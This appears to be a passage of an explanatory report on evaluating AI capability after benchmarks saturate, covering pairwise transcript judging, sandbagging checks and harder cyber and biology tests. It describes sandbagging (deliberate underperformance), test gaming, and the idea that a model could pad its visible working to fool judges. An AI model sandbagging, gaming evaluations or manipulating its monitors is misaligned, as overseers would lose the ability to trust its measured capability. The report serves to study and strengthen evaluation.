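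Anthropic changed the policy, and the change may already have had an effect. Version 3.0 defined its threshold for automated research as compressing two years of past AI progress into one, which Williams and Freund point out is how the company had previously interpreted AI R&D-5. The old policy would have required at least ASL-4 security, designed to stop theft by states, for a model at AI R&D-5. Anthropic's early declaration in November 2026 that it had met the new threshold would be expected if the old policy had discouraged candour. The declaration is also easier to make without the old security requirement attached.

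## Can information still be drawn from a maxed-out test, or the test be renewed?

After Anthropic rewrote its policy, it still had to judge how capable each new model was, and many of its tests were no longer useful for this. But a saturated test mainly loses the information in its score. Each run also produces a transcript, the full record of the model's reasoning, messages and use of tools, which may show that two models solved the same problem quite differently.

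*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that those differences often reveal ability, but that the method can fail badly when a new kind of model appears. Its researchers came from LASR Labs (an AI safety research fellowship), the UK's AI Security Institute and several other institutes.

### Judging how a model reached the right answer

The researchers simulated saturation with already released models. They grouped the models into six-month periods and treated each group in turn as new. The previous group, whose abilities the researchers had measured, served as reference models.

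They then split the tasks in four domains (science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity) into saturated tasks, which the three strongest reference models all solved, and harder tasks, which at least one of them failed. They used the harder tasks to measure each new model's ability with item response theory, and tried to predict that ability from the saturated tasks alone. For the predictions, they used only transcripts with correct answers, so no method could succeed by counting a model's mistakes.

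The main experiment covered 16 new models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026, with up to 100 saturated tasks per domain in each period. The researchers compared four methods with a baseline:

- **Baseline:** Give every new model the average ability of the reference models.
- **Transcript features:** Count 13 properties, such as length, hedging words, self-corrections and tool calls.
- **Embeddings:** Convert each transcript into a list of numbers that represents its content.
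- **Absolute scoring:** Ask a language model to rate one transcript from 1 to 10.
- **Pairwise judging:** Show a language model two correct transcripts for the same task and ask which came from the more capable model.

The table gives the average squared difference between predicted and measured ability, so lower is better.

| Domain | Baseline | Transcript features | Embeddings | Absolute scoring | Pairwise judging |
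|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.70 | 1.69 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 1.57 | 1.29 | 1.48 | 0.26 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Science | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.86 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging cut the overall error by a factor of about 5.3, and the typical miss shrank from about 1.2 to about 0.5 units of ability. None of the other three methods significantly beat the baseline overall on the researchers' main statistical test, which also penalises a method for being confidently wrong. On squared error alone, embeddings and absolute scoring did significantly beat the baseline, but each removed only about a quarter of the error.

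#### From preferences to an ability estimate

The judge is one of the three strongest reference models, so it is usually weaker than the models it assesses. It sees each pair of transcripts twice, in both orders, in case it favours whichever comes first. If it prefers one model to another in w of n comparisons, the researchers express the strength of that preference as

ℓ = ln[(w + 1) / (n − w + 1)]

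They first calculate ℓ for pairs of reference models and fit a sensitivity k, which is how much ℓ rises for each unit of difference in ability. They can then estimate a new model's ability from its comparisons with a reference model r:

estimated ability = ability of r + ℓ / k

If k is 1.5 and the judge prefers the new model in 80 of 100 comparisons, ℓ is about 1.35 and the new model's estimated ability is about 0.9 units above the reference model's. The researchers average these estimates over reference models and benchmarks, giving more weight to benchmarks on which the judge is reliable, and include the reference models' average ability as a starting assumption.

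On one physics question, two models chose the right answer, but the weaker one recalled it as a standard result while the stronger one derived it. The judge comparing them preferred the derivation whichever transcript came first. It missed a mathematical slip in the derivation, so it rewarded the attempt at a proof rather than its correctness. The absolute judge gave both transcripts a 6. A model could presumably learn to show more of its working without becoming more capable, although the poor results from transcript features suggest that judges use more than length and style.

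#### How much of the gain would survive in practice

The factor of 5.3 probably overstates what a developer would gain. The baseline assumes that new models are no better on average than old ones, so almost any method that detects progress will beat it. The researchers did not compare pairwise judging with a forecast that continued the recent trend.

Their definition of saturation was also lenient, because weaker models could still fail a task that the top three reference models had solved. When the researchers kept only tasks that every reference model and every new model had solved, the error from pairwise judging rose from 0.19 to 0.49 times the baseline's. The method remained useful in coding (0.19) and cybersecurity (0.40), improved little on the baseline in mathematics (0.81), and was worse than the baseline in science (1.18).

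The researchers suggest that science transcripts are often short, whereas two models can work through a long coding task in very different ways. This matters for biology, where many of the saturated tests are question sets.

### Which parts of the transcript matter

The researchers removed each third of the transcripts in turn to find where the useful evidence lay. In mathematics and coding, no single third was essential, and in coding any one third was enough to beat the baseline. In cybersecurity, the evidence was concentrated towards the end. Removing the last third raised the error by 0.43, and only the last third beat the baseline by itself.

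They also removed whole types of content. These tests used 40 tasks per domain and period, so the errors for complete transcripts differ slightly from those in the main experiment.

| Content removed | Coding | Cybersecurity | Science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Reasoning | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.51 (not significant) |
| Use of tools | 0.17 | 0.79 | No tools used | No tools used |

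Removing the model's ordinary messages made no significant difference in any domain. The reasoning mattered most, and without it, the error in science was higher than the baseline's 0.65. Developers of closed models usually hide the reasoning, so the method would be much less useful to outside reviewers who see only the visible answers.

The method still worked to some degree on closed models. The researchers tested six on coding, including Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and hid every model's reasoning to make the comparison fair. Pairwise judging beat the baseline on all six, by varying amounts. The researchers did not test closed models in the other three domains.

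The researchers also used transcripts from one domain to predict ability in another. Coding transcripts predicted cybersecurity ability well, and vice versa, with errors of about 0.35. Both predicted mathematics and science ability about as well as those subjects' own transcripts did, but mathematics and science transcripts did no better than the baseline at predicting coding or cybersecurity ability. Long tasks with tools may therefore reveal something about general ability that short questions do not, but the researchers could not separate the effect of the format from that of the subject.

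### Where the judges went wrong

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* also covers earlier periods to see whether the method was stable. Mathematics and science had data back to early 2024, giving five periods for each subject. Pairwise judging failed to beat the baseline in four of these ten cases: mathematics in early 2024, early 2025 and early 2026, and science in late 2024.

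In two of these failures, the error was the same as the baseline's, probably because the judge could not tell the reference models apart, in which case the method falls back on their average. The early 2026 failure is more worrying because it involved recent models and its error was 0.57, compared with the baseline's 0.41.

The judge's estimates were least accurate for mathematics in early 2025, when the first openly available reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering. The average squared error was 0.24 for three ordinary models but 6.20 for five reasoning models, whose abilities the judge underestimated by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The best mathematics model of late 2025 was only about 2.4 units above the best of late 2024, so these underestimates were roughly as large as a year of progress.

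Removing the reasoning text reduced the error only to 3.37, which suggests that unfamiliar text was not the only reason the judges did poorly. Predictions from the transcript features were much worse, with an average squared error of 578, presumably because they extrapolated from much longer transcripts.

Pairwise judging was about as accurate for models far above the strongest reference model as for models close to it. It became less accurate when the way models worked changed, and when the reference models were older. The error in predicting the science ability of early 2026 models was 0.25 with references from late 2025, 0.47 with references from early 2025, and 10.39 with references from 2023.

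### Why a ranking is not a rule-out

Pairwise judging can show how a new model compares with older ones. Like a test score, though, it can't show where a capability threshold lies without outside evidence, such as uplift trials with the older models.

Suppose a developer somehow knows that the threshold is at an ability of 2, and pairwise judging puts a new model at 1.5. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, the model has a 16% chance of being past the threshold. In the earlier cost example, safeguards were worth having when the risk was above 5%, so the developer should still apply them. The estimate would have to be below about 1.2 to bring the risk under 5%. If the new model also worked differently from its predecessors, as reasoning models did, the estimate could be too low by several times that margin.

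The method is better suited to deciding when to spend money on other tests. If a new model appears clearly stronger than its predecessor, the developer could run uplift trials and call in experts. Pairwise judging could also support a claim that a model is no stronger than an older one, like the one Anthropic made when comparing Claude Opus 5 with Mythos 5. The computing would be relatively cheap, at $55 to $105 for each six-month group of models.

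Pairwise judging still requires harder tests, because the researchers needed unsaturated tasks to measure the reference models. A developer with no such tasks left could keep using the last set of reference models for a while, but they would become less useful over time. Adding more saturated tasks doesn't solve this either, because extra comparisons sometimes only reinforced the judge's mistakes.

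### Smaller uses of a saturated test

A retired test can help detect faults or sandbagging because a strong model should get nearly every question right. If a model has a 98% chance of answering each of 40 questions correctly, it will get 35 or fewer right only about once in 850 attempts. On a harder 40-question test where it averages 20 right, it would get 15 or fewer about 8% of the time by chance. An unexpectedly low score is therefore a much clearer warning on the easy test. This check would miss a model that did well on easy questions and held back only on hard ones.

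Anthropic's AI research tests include a drop of this kind. Claude Opus 5 did better than Claude Opus 4.7 on four old tasks, but its error on the hard forecasting task was 5.68, compared with 4.78 for the older model. Opus 5 therefore missed the threshold of 5.3, which Opus 4.7 had met. Anthropic did not explain the result, which could be due to chance or to the model's habit of excessive checking.

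Transcripts can help distinguish such explanations. Anthropic used an automated grader to check 850 transcripts from Claude Opus 5's tests in biology, cybersecurity and AI research for signs of sandbagging. The grader raised at least slight concern about 18. In 16 of them, the model had found a way to earn extra points but declined to use it because it considered this gaming the test. Its scores in those cases may be lower than a model that gamed the test could get, but they don't suggest that Opus 5 was hiding dangerous skill. Anthropic saw no sandbagging that would have affected its results.

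#### Scores without a maximum

Some tests have no top score, so they can keep separating models. Anthropic stopped listing most of the AI research tasks that it scores between 0 and 1, because they no longer distinguished recent generations, but it kept the tasks that measure speed-ups. On one of these, the kernel task, the best speed-up rose from 372 times for Claude Opus 4.7 to 431 times for Mythos 5 and 449 times for Claude Opus 5.

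These numbers are easier to compare than to interpret. Anthropic's estimates of the time an expert would need stop at a 300-fold speed-up. An open-ended score has no maximum for models to reach, but once they pass its highest threshold, a developer still can't rule anything out with it.

#### Attempts, time and better summaries

Two models with perfect scores may also differ in how easily they got them. A model that succeeds on 90% of tries needs 1.1 tries on average, while one that succeeds on 20% needs five. If a test allows 30 tries, both will almost certainly succeed. The difference matters to an attacker if each try costs money or risks detection. Developers can report success on the first attempt, the average cost of a solution, or results under several time limits.

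Anthropic also got more from an old biology task, Dyno Therapeutics' RNA design task, by summarising its results differently. It had previously reported each model's best design and its accuracy over all sequences, but found that the median design and the accuracy on the top 5% of sequences separated recent models better. Anthropic also gave each model eight graded reports from earlier attempts and 24 hours to improve on them. Claude Opus 5 had matched or slightly beaten Mythos 5 under the ordinary rules, but fell slightly behind it on most measures in this version. The changed conditions required no new set of questions, and they revealed a difference that Anthropic also saw in longer research tasks.

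### How long harder replacements have lasted

Developers and testing institutes have mostly responded to saturation by making harder tests. CyberGym was one of the tests they replaced. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 66% on it in February 2026, and by July Anthropic considered it saturated and had dropped it.

The table shows some of the harder tests in use by July and the best results that Anthropic reported.

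| Test | What makes it harder | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model training, hard version | The code is already optimised | Claude Opus 5: 14.2× speed-up, against a bar of 4× |
| Firefox 147 | The model must turn a crash into a working exploit | Mythos 5: succeeded in 88.4% of attempts |
| ExploitBench | 16 steps towards full control of a browser's code engine | Mythos 5: 78% of the steps over three attempts |
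| CyScenarioBench | Long operations with monitoring and simulated employees | Mythos 5: 47.0% of attempts |
| Doing Life | A simulated network with basic security | Claude Opus 5: 22 of 23 steps, never completed |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | Mythos Preview: completed in 3 of 10 attempts |

Some replacement tests had little room left from the start. Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5 had both passed the threshold on the hard version of the training task in the first results Anthropic reported for it. But the hard version still showed a difference between them, with speed-ups of 14.2 times for Opus 5 and 8.4 times for Mythos 5, while their results on the easy version were almost equal.

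The Firefox test also became outdated quickly. Anthropic built it from crashes that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, and within months Mythos 5 was turning them into full exploits in nearly nine out of ten attempts. Claude Opus 5 did so in 52.4% of attempts, so the test still had some use for comparing models.

Partial credit can extend a test's range at both the low and high ends. On ExploitBench, Claude Opus 4.8 produced two complete exploits and Claude Sonnet 5 produced none, so they would look almost identical on that measure. When Anthropic counted intermediate steps, Opus 4.8 completed 40% and Sonnet 5 31%. Among the strongest models, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 were close on steps but further apart on complete exploits, with 132 and 99 respectively.

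The UK's AI Security Institute built Doing Life as a harder version of The Last Ones, an earlier network simulation that Claude Opus 5 completed in 8 of 10 attempts. Doing Life has antivirus software on every machine, no outdated protocols, and digitally signed traffic. Opus 5's best attempt got one step further than any other model's, but on average it completed fewer steps than the two Mythos models. The institute noted that nobody actively defends these networks. A version with live defenders would be a bigger advance than another few steps, because it would test something the current simulations omit.

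Test renewal has been weaker in AI research. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, complained that the autonomy tests were fully saturated, that Anthropic was relying on "vibes", and that there were "no signs of fixing this". The harder training task is a small counterexample, but Anthropic said that none of these automated tasks affected its decision, so his objection is right about the evidence behind that decision.

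In biology, the older DNA screening test was not yet saturated. Claude Opus 5 evaded at least one screening method for 7 of 10 pathogens, and the first level of concern required all 10. But Anthropic was not confident that score differences on this test reflected differences in real-world ability, so a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

### Who can write the next test?

Renewal depends on the few experts who can write questions at the frontier, as Esposito and Zhang argue. In their model, a score s is a noisy measure of a model's true quality q:

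s = q + ξ + ε / B

Here ξ is a systematic bias, ε is random error, and B is the test's validity, which falls as its questions become too easy for models. Because B divides the error, halving B quadruples the random variance. New hard questions can restore B, but they don't remove a bias that comes from testing the wrong skill. For example, a harder biology quiz may rank models well and still give little evidence of whether they could help someone make a weapon.

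Writing hard questions requires deep knowledge of a field, judgement that experts can't reduce to rules, and an understanding of how AI models fail. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a question rises faster and faster as the question gets harder, because few people have all these skills and hiring more ordinary annotators can't replace them.

Their evidence comes from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation. In data on more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance, those doing the hardest quarter of tasks earned a pay premium about 28 percentage points higher than those doing the easiest quarter, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience. This shows that difficult evaluation work costs more, but not that costs accelerate as the model assumes, and the data don't cover virology or cybersecurity.

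Private companies also have too little reason to pay for good tests, according to Esposito and Zhang, because the benefits also go to regulators, competitors and the public. If a test's value to society grows with the square root of the money spent on it, a company that captures only a fifth of that value would spend just 4% of the amount that is best for society. Shared projects can reduce the problem. ExploitGym, a set of 869 real vulnerabilities, came from a collaboration between universities, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Government institutes can also pay for tests that no single company would fund.

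Cybersecurity tests also suggest that the supply of expert question-writers does not always limit the making of new tests. ExploitGym took its vulnerabilities from public records, and a model found the crashes used in the Firefox test. In both, the tested model has to obtain or copy a secret that it could reach only with a working exploit, so a program can check most of the result. ExploitGym still needs a judge to confirm that the model used the intended vulnerability, and in Anthropic's runs the judge was the same model that took the test.

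Biology has fewer such shortcuts. Dyno's unpublished laboratory measurements provide answers that no model could have memorised, but the experiments had to be done first. A test of weapons-relevant work can't safely include the final step, so experts have to write the tasks and often grade them too. The argument about scarce experts is therefore most convincing in biology, where Anthropic and OpenAI first became unable to rule out that a model had crossed a capability threshold.

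Esposito and Zhang recommend that test-makers keep their live questions secret but publish their procedures, including who wrote the questions, how they checked for leaks, and when they retire a saturated test. Akhtar and colleagues studied too few private benchmarks to show whether secrecy helps. In biology, secrecy is necessary anyway because the questions may be dangerous, so outsiders would depend even more on published procedures and independent reviewers with access to the tests.
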